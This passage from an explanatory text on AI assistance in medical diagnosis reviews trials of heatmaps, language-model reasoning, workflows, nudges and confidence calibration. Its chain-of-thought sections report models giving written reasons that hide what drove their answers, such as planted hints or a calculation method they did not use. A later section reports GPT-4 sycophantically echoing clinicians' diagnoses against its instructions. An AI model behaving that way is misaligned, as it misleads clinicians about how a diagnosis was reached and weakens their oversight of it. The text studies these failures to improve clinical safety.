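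Heatmaps also look worse than the alternatives partly because researchers have tested them more rigorously. Their disappointing results come from experiments that measured diagnoses, such as the one with 35 neurosurgeons. The two low-risk studies that favour the alternatives relied mainly on measures such as satisfaction, trust and usefulness. Heatmaps do well on those too, with Grad-CAM maps scoring highly for clarity and trust in a survey of 97 clinicians. Examples and named features may still prove better, since they give clinicians something to compare, but no study in the review establishes that they help clinicians catch more of an AI's errors than heatmaps do.

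Settling the question will take much larger experiments. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that confirming an effect as small as the one they saw would require about 6,000 diagnoses, or more than 330 readers at 18 X-rays each.

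## Written reasoning from language models

A language model can state the comparison that a box or heatmap leaves out. Given the X-ray of the man with the cough, it might write that the base of the right lung is white, that the white area hides the edge of the diaphragm and that the heart is a normal size, so pneumonia is more likely than heart failure. A physician can check the three findings against the film, but the text does not show whether the model's diagnosis depended on any of them.

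### How a model writes its reasons

A language model is a network trained to predict how a text continues. If the request includes an X-ray, part of the system converts the image into lists of numbers, which the model processes together with the words. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so reasons written before a diagnosis can influence it. Asking a model to write its reasons first is known as chain-of-thought prompting, and it often makes answers more accurate. Reasons written after the diagnosis cannot have produced it, though a reader may find them just as convincing.

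Training on medical texts also explains why a model's reasons sound right. Texts about pneumonia usually mention fever, a cough and a white patch on the X-ray, so a model that is about to answer "pneumonia" will tend to mention them too, even if its answer depended on a label showing that the X-ray was taken at the bedside.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Researchers traced the internal activity of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation resembled looking up the rough sum of two numbers of about that size. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

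Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite could change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning, which rules out reasons written to fit an answer already reached. The explanation must include every important cause. The steps must also follow from one another, although an honest report of bad reasoning would fail this condition. A physician reading the text can judge only the fourth condition. The other three concern the model, and testing them requires changing something and running the model again.

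### Tests on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly. For each reasoning step, a model had to quote the supporting words from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

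That figure may understate how much the answer depends on the reasoning. If a patient has five signs of pneumonia, a good doctor would make the same diagnosis from any four of them. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

The results of the second test are harder to dismiss. This test added a line to the question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell to between 15% and 27%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that omitted the hint would have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign that the answer came from the hint.

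Hospital requests often contain similar hints. If an emergency doctor writes "pneumonia?" on a chest X-ray request, a model may return "pneumonia" with a list of supporting findings, and the doctor may mistake this for an independent second opinion. A question mark on a form is a much weaker hint than those in the experiment, so the effect may well be smaller. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with planted hints can overstate unfaithfulness.

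In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed many clinical details in questions put to language models, including patients' age and sex, the severity of their condition and whether a finding was present. In one example, a model had correctly answered that acetazolamide prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model gave the same answer, and its reasoning was still about the acute illness. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

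Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so most of the unchanged answers are not mistakes. Some of the unchanged reasoning may also be acceptable, since an explanation can leave out a patient's age if it makes no difference. Cases like the mountain sickness question are stronger evidence of a problem, because the reasoning describes a different patient from the one in the question. The 11 models were also fairly small, and newer and larger ones may do better.

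A correct answer is poor evidence that a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached that answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct clinical answers often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones, perhaps because a model can recognise a familiar case without working through the steps. A panel of doctors grading the text would not find the problem either. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist tests what an explanation states, and that an explanation can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. Many developers still treat the written steps as an account of how the model worked. When Barez and colleagues had a language model classify recent papers on chain-of-thought, 14 of the 35 medical papers did this.

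As Fok and Weld argue, a physician can check the stated findings even if the reasoning is unfaithful. But the text may omit what influenced the diagnosis. A physician who confirms all the findings may conclude that the model assessed the film properly when it actually repeated the guess on the request form. It is safer to read the text as an argument for the diagnosis and not to infer anything from what it omits.

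### An experiment with 101 radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text helps doctors. The study recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images per case. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

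The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. They left GPT-4's mistakes in the outputs.

| | Diagnosis, little explanation | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
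| Radiologists in the group (24 more had no AI) | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed GPT-4: diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed GPT-4: diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
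| Followed GPT-4: diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed GPT-4: diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

For the ranked list, "followed" means that the radiologist gave the first diagnosis on it.

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a significant gain over working without AI. It also beat the diagnosis with little explanation by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the ranked list by 9.7 (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow or overrule GPT-4.

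The bottom row of the table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step reasoning 30.4% of the time and the output with little explanation 30.6% of the time, so the added reasoning made them no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Bad reasoning did not seem to put them off either, since they followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). These figures rest on few cases, because GPT-4's step-by-step diagnoses were wrong in only four of the 20, but they provide no evidence that radiologists used the reasoning to catch errors.

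The reasoning didn't make wrong answers more persuasive either, and that counts in its favour. Fluent text could easily have done so.

### Where the 12 points came from

Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being more accurate when asked to explain step by step. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases, against 15 when asked only for a diagnosis. If radiologists are right 91% of the time when the AI is right and, say, 30% of the time when it is wrong, one extra correct case in 20 raises their average by about 3 points. That would be a large part of the 7.2-point advantage over the diagnosis with little explanation.

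Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways of controlling for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. When they adjusted for correctness in a statistical model, step-by-step reasoning kept a significant advantage over both other formats. The advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the diagnosis and little explanation, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list.

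Those percentages match whole numbers of correct answers if the comparison covered eight cases. The scores are so high that GPT-4 was probably right on every case. The comparison therefore suggests that the three formats convey a correct diagnosis about equally well, but it can't show which is best when the diagnosis is wrong.

One published case shows how much the wording of a request to GPT-4 can affect the result. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it, and tumours in her liver and spine. The step-by-step output gave the correct diagnosis, melanoma of the eye. The ranked list of five diagnoses began with metastatic carcinoma and omitted melanoma, so comparing its entries would not have led a clinician to the right answer.

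The step-by-step output gives the diagnosis first and the reasons afterwards, so in this case the visible steps did not lead to the answer. One step is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the only information under that heading is that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue. The case description contains no laboratory finding from that tissue, so a radiologist who read the headings would have counted one piece of evidence too many.

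This case also suggests a possible reason for the table's contrast between 80.0% and 30.4%, because the formats were wrong on different cases. "Metastatic carcinoma" is a reasonable diagnosis for this patient, and if many of the list's errors were near misses like this one, radiologists would have followed them more often in any format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest another cause, that five named options look like a complete set and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. They also suggest that the lists lacked explicit reasoning, but the published example includes a reason for each entry and sometimes a reason against it. A ranked list helps physicians compare diagnoses, which they need according to the previous section, but ranking one diagnosis first also amounts to recommending it.

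None of the formats met Fok and Weld's standard, because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. Even the radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning would have done better on average by copying GPT-4's answer each time.

The setting may also have made the reasoning unusually easy to check. In the melanoma case, the written description already listed the scan findings, so a radiologist could compare GPT-4's text with that description. Nobody has yet described the X-ray of the man with the cough. To check a sentence about his diaphragm, the physician has to look at the image again, which takes more effort and skill.

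### Whether training protects physicians

Hospitals often propose training as the solution to overreliance on AI. Qazi and colleagues tested AI-trained physicians in a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the 44 participants worked in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

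Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

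| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These are averages over all six cases, and in three of those the advice had no errors for either group. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians who received errors named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so many may not have read the advice, and the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

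The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not make physicians safe from wrong advice. The course may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done much worse, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may have arisen because the second group lacked help on three cases, as in the mammography experiment, rather than because the errors misled them.

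Physicians can learn in a general course that language models produce convincing mistakes, but they need case-specific information on the screen to recognize which recommendations are wrong. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, trained physicians who saw accuracy cues with the recommendations scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

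### Tying each statement to its evidence

Another way to make the text specific to the case is to connect every statement to the thing it describes. A *grounded* radiology report does this for images, so that clicking on a finding shows the region where it is supposed to be. The same principle works for laboratory results and earlier notes. A grounded draft for the man with the cough might look like this:

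| Statement in the draft | What it links to | What the physician checks |
|---|---|---|
| "White area at the right base hides the edge of the diaphragm" | That region of the film | Whether the edge is hidden there |
| "White cell count raised" | The dated laboratory result | The patient, the date and the value |
| "No fluid around the lungs" | The lower outer corners of both lungs, where fluid would collect | Whether both corners are sharp |
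| "New since last year" | Last year's film, side by side | Whether the area was clear then |
| "Pneumonia is more likely than heart failure" | The statements above | Whether they are enough, and what is missing |

The link in the third row is important because an AI's misses often appear in a draft as reassuring negatives. Developers may be tempted to link only positive findings, since an absent finding has no location, but a physician can check "no fluid" quickly if the link leads to where fluid would show. The last row has no link to the image because it is an inference. Printing it in the same style as the observations would make it look like another observation.

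Software can check some of these links before the physician sees them. In the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, each step had to contain an exact quotation from the question. A program can instantly confirm that a quoted sentence is in the patient's record or that a number matches the laboratory system, and reject the statement if not. It can't easily confirm that the quotation supports the conclusion.

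Links to image regions are less reliable because the model has to draw a box around each region, and many models do this poorly. For now, a hospital can expect reliable links to laboratory values and earlier reports, but should test links to image regions on its own images.

### Co-Annotator

*Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this approach with doctors training in ophthalmology. The doctors had to recognise wet age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow and leak beneath the retina, on the kind of retinal scan that De Fauw and colleagues used. For each eye, they looked at five slices of the scan, chose between "normal" and "wet macular degeneration", and wrote down the signs they saw, such as fluid within the retina.

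Co-Annotator gives them two things. One is a heatmap that they can switch on and off. Li and colleagues recorded where retina specialists looked on similar scans, then trained a network to reduce two errors at once:

total error = error in the diagnosis + α × mismatch between the network's attention and the specialists' gaze

A larger α makes the heatmap resemble the specialists' gaze more closely. The heatmap then predicts where an expert would look, which is useful to a trainee even if it doesn't explain the diagnosis.

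In Li and colleagues' system, a language model trained partly on specialists' dictation drafts a comment. They designed it to use only 12 terms for signs of disease, and the doctor can keep, change or delete each term. A short list of agreed terms is easier to check than free prose because a finding such as "fluid under the retina" is either present or absent.

In the main experiment, eight trainees from two New York hospitals read 15 eyes without help, 15 with both aids and 15 more without.

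| | Before | With Co-Annotator | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 83.3% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| Correct diagnoses per minute | 3.40 | 4.76 | 4.02 |
| Time per eye | 26.0 s | 22.1 s | 19.6 s |
| Time spent editing the comment | 7.2 s | 2.4 s | 5.7 s |
| Signs recorded per diseased eye | 1.11 | 5.36 | 1.87 |

With the aids, the trainees made 40% more correct diagnoses per minute and spent 67% less time editing comments (p = 0.023 for both). Accuracy also rose, but not significantly (p = 0.094). Practice probably explains part of the gain in speed, because every trainee completed the three stages in the same order and they were fastest per eye in the last stage, after the aids were removed.

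The trainees kept 85.5% of the 497 signs that the model suggested, deleted the rest and added 19 of their own. Li and colleagues interpret this as active editing. The deletions show that the trainees were reading the draft. In an earlier experiment with the text alone, they deleted "hemorrhage", a risky suggestion from outside the approved list, 71% of the time. But Li and colleagues did not count how many of the kept signs were correct. In separate tests, the model answered yes-or-no questions about individual signs correctly 80% of the time. If its drafts were about as reliable, some of the signs the trainees kept were wrong, and these mistakes account for part of the fivefold increase in recorded signs.

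The editing time raises the same doubt. The model suggested about four signs per eye, and the trainees spent 2.4 seconds on the comment, or roughly 0.6 seconds per sign. They may have compared the draft with the scan before editing it, since they took 13.3 seconds to reach a diagnosis with the aids and 10.8 seconds without them. Even so, they seem unlikely to have checked every sign carefully.

The draft was not linked to the heatmap. A trainee who read "fluid within the retina" could not click on the phrase to see where the fluid was, and had to guess which part of the heatmap it referred to. Several trainees tried to match the text to highlighted spots, and one said that finding a match "gave me confidence". Relying on such a match is risky, because a heatmap trained on experts' gaze highlights whatever experts tend to look at, which may include a place where the draft wrongly reports a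 sign. One trainee complained, "Just telling me where to look isn't enough." The trainees repeatedly asked for links between the text and the heatmap, and for fewer, more precise highlights.

Li and colleagues propose adding those links and requiring the doctor to make a decision about each suggested sign, which may matter as much. In the version they tested, a suggested sign stayed in the comment unless the trainee deleted it, so doing nothing counted as agreement. In the proposed version, nothing enters the patient's record until the doctor chooses to keep, edit or delete it, and the software logs each choice. A tired doctor could still click "keep" every time, but a finding the doctor never looked at would no longer enter the record by default.

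Hospitals buy drafting software mainly to save time, and confirming each item reduces that saving. If each confirmation takes five seconds, a draft with six findings adds 30 seconds per film, or 50 minutes over 100 films. A hospital that can't spare the time could require confirmation only for findings that would change the patient's treatment, including negative ones such as "no pneumothorax", and leave the rest as ordinary editable text.

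## Deciding when to show the output, and when to withhold it

After choosing a display, a hospital still has to decide when clinicians see it. For the man with the cough, the outline and the draft report could be on the screen when the physician opens his X-ray, appear only after the physician has recorded a diagnosis, or stay hidden unless the physician asks for them. The software could also move his X-ray up the reading list without showing the physician either one.

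### Five workflows

| Workflow | Steps | Clinician's extra time | Error it guards against | Error it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The output appears with the film, and the clinician reads both and decides | Least | Findings the clinician would have overlooked | Anchoring on a wrong output |
| Clinician-first | The clinician records an answer, sees the output, then keeps or changes the answer | A second look at every case | Anchoring on the AI | Giving up a right answer afterwards |
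| Independent second reader | The clinician and the AI read separately, and another clinician settles disagreements | One more reading per disagreement | A mistake by only one of them | Mistakes they share |
| AI on request | The clinician reads the film and opens the output only if it seems useful | Only on the cases opened | Needless influence on easy cases | Mistakes the clinician feels sure about |
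| Hidden sorting | The AI's score sets the order of the list or the number of readers, and nobody sees the output | None | Delay for urgent patients | Sick patients with low scores |

When the AI acts as an independent second reader, neither reader's answer can influence the other's, but the safety of the design depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each classify 1,000 films as normal or abnormal, and each gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on about 10 films and they disagree on 180, which go to a third reader. If both tend to miss faint lesions, they might share 50 mistakes and disagree on only 100 films. The third reader then has less work, but five times as many errors go through without review. A low rate of disagreement therefore doesn't show that the system is safe.

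Showing AI output only on request is less cautious than it sounds, because clinicians tend to ask when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to recognise a wrong answer. In the trial of AI-trained physicians described in the last section, consulting ChatGPT was optional, and the planted errors still lowered the physicians' scores.

Sorting the films without marking them still gives the radiologist a hint. A radiologist who knows that the software puts suspicious films first may read the top of the list more carefully than the bottom. A hospital can limit this by mixing some randomly chosen films into the top of the list, but some urgent patients will then wait slightly longer.

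### Who should go first

Clinicians defer less to an AI when they have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer to finish. In a dermatology experiment described in the next section, primary care physicians and members of the public both did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion first.

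Forming their own answer first only partly protects clinicians from a model's errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers before and after they received advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% interval 51.0% to 78.4%). Physicians therefore followed good advice nearly twice as often as bad, but they still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted.

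*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from.

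The AI was GPT-4 with a long set of custom instructions. Physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case, read the AI's ranked diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then wrote their answers. Those in the clinician-first group first worked alone with ordinary references, then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised what they had written. In both groups, the system could also show the physician's and the AI's diagnoses side by side, with a short critique of each.

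| | No AI | Clinician-first | AI-first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Average time per case | Not compared | 688 seconds | 631 seconds | Not compared |

Both the AI-first and clinician-first groups scored significantly higher than physicians without AI, a baseline taken from the clinician-first group's answers before they saw the AI output. The 3-point difference between the two groups was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). This conflicts with the usual advice that clinicians read the case before seeing the AI output, since an early suggestion helped more with the decisions that most affect a patient.

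The two bodies of evidence are easier to reconcile when we consider the AI's accuracy. Everett and colleagues' AI scored 12 points higher than the unaided physicians, and nobody had planted errors in its output, so any workflow that made physicians defer more would probably have raised their scores. Suppose that clinicians who see the AI first are right 95% of the time when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, and that clinicians who answer first are right 90% and 50% of the time. By the formula from the first section, the AI-first group has higher joint accuracy whenever the AI is right on more than 80% of cases. If the AI is right on 90%, joint accuracy is 88.5% for the AI-first group and 86.0% for the clinician-first group. But of the AI's 100 errors per 1,000 cases, 70 end as wrong diagnoses in the AI-first group, compared with 50 in the clinician-first group. A hospital that mainly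 wants a safeguard against the AI's mistakes could reasonably have clinicians answer first and accept the lower joint accuracy.

We can't tell from the trial which order catches more of those mistakes, because Everett and colleagues did not report scores separately for cases in which the AI was wrong. They did find that consulting the AI second could do harm, since the clinician-first group's score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases, although it rose in 36%. Fourteen of the group's 43 physicians wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required case and answers, but all 14 changed some of their answers after reading its analysis.

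Clinician-first reading took 57 seconds longer per case, or about 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or 15%, and statistically significant. If those proportions held for a radiologist who spends two minutes on a film, recording an answer first would add roughly 11 to 18 seconds. But the hospital would have a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's output. Mock jurors have also judged radiologists more favorably when they read a scan both before and after seeing that output, as discussed in a later section.

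### Anchoring the AI

The same trial also found that the AI tended to repeat the clinician's answers, even though its instructions told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases, but in only 3% of AI-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

This tendency is called *sycophancy*. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the effect in simulated exchanges in which models received reasoning from either an expert clinician or a deliberately misleading one. As the title indicates, a clinician's input can make the advice better or worse.

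A physician who suspects pneumonia and then sees it at the top of the AI's list will feel more certain. But if the model is repeating the physician's own diagnosis, its agreement adds no evidence and replaces a disagreement that might have exposed a mistake.

The software can send the model only the case, store the result, and show it once the physician has recorded an answer. This takes none of the physician's time. It would also allow a fairer experiment, because Everett and colleagues' two groups differed both in when the physicians saw the model's output and in what the model had received. Some of the AI-first group's advantage may have come from getting better advice.

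### Giving AI and radiologists separate tasks

Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard Medical School, and the cardiologist Eric Topol think that much of this effort is misdirected. In a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, they argue for *role separation*, in which the AI and the radiologist each do a different part of the work. Their starting point, Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, is that assistive AI does not always improve diagnosis. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists with AI sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes discount its correct findings. They argue that if neither habit is easy to train away, it is better not to have the AI and the radiologist work on the same question.

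The proposal has three versions. In the first, the AI does the initial part of the job and hands over to the radiologist. In the second, the radiologist goes first and the AI follows. The third divides the patients between them. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, software would sort scans by complexity and clarity, and then the AI would handle some, radiologists others, and both would share the rest.

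The strongest evidence for the editorial's premise is that assisted clinicians often do no better than the AI alone. This was true of the radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning and of the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial. But those physicians still improved by 7 to 10 points with a custom workflow. In an earlier trial that used the same cases and an ordinary chat interface, physicians did not improve significantly with a language model that, alone, scored about as well as the AI in the later trial. Poor design therefore seems to explain some of the failure of assistance, although the physicians in the later trial were also more used to generative AI (8% had never tried it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial).

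Dividing the patients also moves the risk to the point where the software sorts them. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 screening mammograms, 60 show a cancer. The software clears 5,000 as normal, including three of those 60. At two minutes per mammogram, this saves radiologists about 167 hours, but nobody looks at the three women's mammograms. Radiologists might have missed some of those cancers too, so the software could add fewer than three missed cancers, and radiologists might use the saved time to find more cancers elsewhere. But a display can't help clinicians catch errors on mammograms they never open, so the hospital would have to find those errors by auditing a random sample of the cleared mammograms.

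The sequential versions have a different weakness when the AI summarizes the patient's history for the radiologist to read before the film. What the summary includes can anchor the radiologist just as a diagnosis would. For the man with the cough, a summary that opens with "known heart failure" suggests fluid in the lungs without stating it as the diagnosis. The separation is cleaner when the radiologist interprets the film first and the AI only turns the findings into a report, because the AI then suggests no diagnosis.

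Rajpurkar accepts in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that the technology is "not there yet." He is waiting for systems that can handle the range of work a senior resident does, and suggests that independent bodies might certify them. The evidence for shared reading is also limited. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, observes that most studies evaluate algorithms without looking at how radiologists work with them. Researchers need a trial that gives some patients shared reading and others divided reading, and compares the cancers found and missed.

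### Making clinicians pause

When the AI and the clinician both work on a case, a designer can have the system interrupt the clinician at the moment when agreeing with the AI would be easiest. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*. Medicine has long used other forms of it, such as the checklist a surgical team reads aloud before the first cut.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard University (2021) tested three ways of delaying AI advice on 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One version showed the advice only when the person clicked for it. Another asked for a decision first and then allowed a change, and the third made the person wait before the advice appeared. The first two are simplified versions of the on-request and clinician-first workflows.

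Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice and its explanation were shown from the start. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Choosing a substitute for rice is very different from reading a chest X-ray, but clinicians could plausibly dislike these designs too. A ten-second wait on each of 100 films adds about 17 minutes to a radiologist's day, nearly all of it on films where the AI was right.

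A *nudge* is gentler because it directs attention without blocking anything. Qazi and colleagues tested one with 72 physicians trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial of accuracy cues from the last section. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

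The nudge had two parts. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation also had a percentage and a traffic light beside it. According to the trial's registry entry, the software set the light's colour by averaging confidence ratings for the recommendation from three language models, each from a different company. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

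Suppose the line at the top reads 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% average 99%, but the light is still orange. This strictness makes false reassurance rarer, but physicians who see orange on most cases may stop noticing it.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues didn't force anyone to wait, and a coloured light takes only a moment to read, so they probably add little time themselves. Any further checking prompted by a red light would take longer, but the trial was poorly suited to detecting this because physicians had about 75 minutes for six cases.

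The result may not fully carry over to clinical use, where the light would have to turn red for errors the model makes itself. In the study, researchers wrote errors into otherwise sound recommendations, and a second model may spot such errors easily. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models trained on much the same medical texts may share it and rate the advice highly. One of the three raters was also GPT-5.1, the model that gave the advice. A hospital that wants to copy the nudge should first collect real errors from its own tool and count how many get a red light.

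The nudge probably worked more because the light marked which cases deserved a second look than because it made physicians pause. The general reminder at the top could not have identified those cases. But every physician in the nudge group saw both the light and the reminder, so the trial can't separate their effects.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The traffic light is one way to express confidence, and its usefulness depends entirely on the number behind it. An image classifier gets that number from its last layer, which produces a raw value *z* for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns these values into percentages that add up to 100:

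confidence in answer *k* = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T*, the *temperature*, is normally 1. For the man with the cough, suppose the raw values are 3 for pneumonia, 1 for heart failure and 0 for neither. Softmax gives pneumonia 84%, heart failure 11% and neither 4%. If the developer finds that the network's stated confidence is usually too high, raising *T* to 2 changes the figures to 63%, 23% and 14%. Pneumonia is still the answer, and the change adds no information about the patient. Developers choose *T* using cases with known diagnoses, so that the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right.

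A language model can give a confidence score for its diagnosis when the user asks for one, but the score is also generated text and may reflect how confident medical writing usually sounds. Another method is to run the same case many times and count how often the model gives the same diagnosis. Everett and colleagues noticed that their system could give different physicians different diagnoses for an identical case. This variation is a nuisance in a clinic, but if the system answers "pneumonia" in only six runs out of ten, it is a useful warning, although repeated runs can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

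To check calibration, a hospital groups cases with confirmed diagnoses by the confidence that the tool stated, then counts how many answers in each group were right. An invented tool produces these results on 1,000 cases:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Average stated confidence | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 69% | 100 | 60% | 55 (55%) | 5 points |
| 70% to 89% | 300 | 80% | 195 (65%) | 15 points |
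| 90% to 100% | 600 | 95% | 480 (80%) | 15 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.6 × 15 = 14 points. The gap in the top row could be due to chance, because with 100 cases we can estimate the true rate only to within about 10 points either way.

The bottom row matters most to a clinician. Of the tool's 270 errors, 120 have a stated confidence of 90% or more. A physician who double-checks only the answers below 90% would review 400 cases and miss those 120 errors, which are 44% of the total.

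A tool's confidence figures can be perfectly calibrated and still not help clinicians choose which answers to check. For example, a tool that is right in 73% of cases would be perfectly calibrated if it printed "73%" beside every answer. Buyers should therefore ask how closely the figures match the tool's actual accuracy and how much lower they are for wrong answers than for right ones. Both need to be checked again when the tool moves to another hospital, because a score that means a 90% chance of pneumonia in an intensive care unit means a much lower chance in a clinic where few patients have it.

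### Overconfident models

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a set of difficult scans compiled by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests whether general-purpose models recognise their limits. The first version had 50 cases and measured only accuracy. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy of 83% for expert radiologists, 51% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for trainees and 30% for GPT-5.

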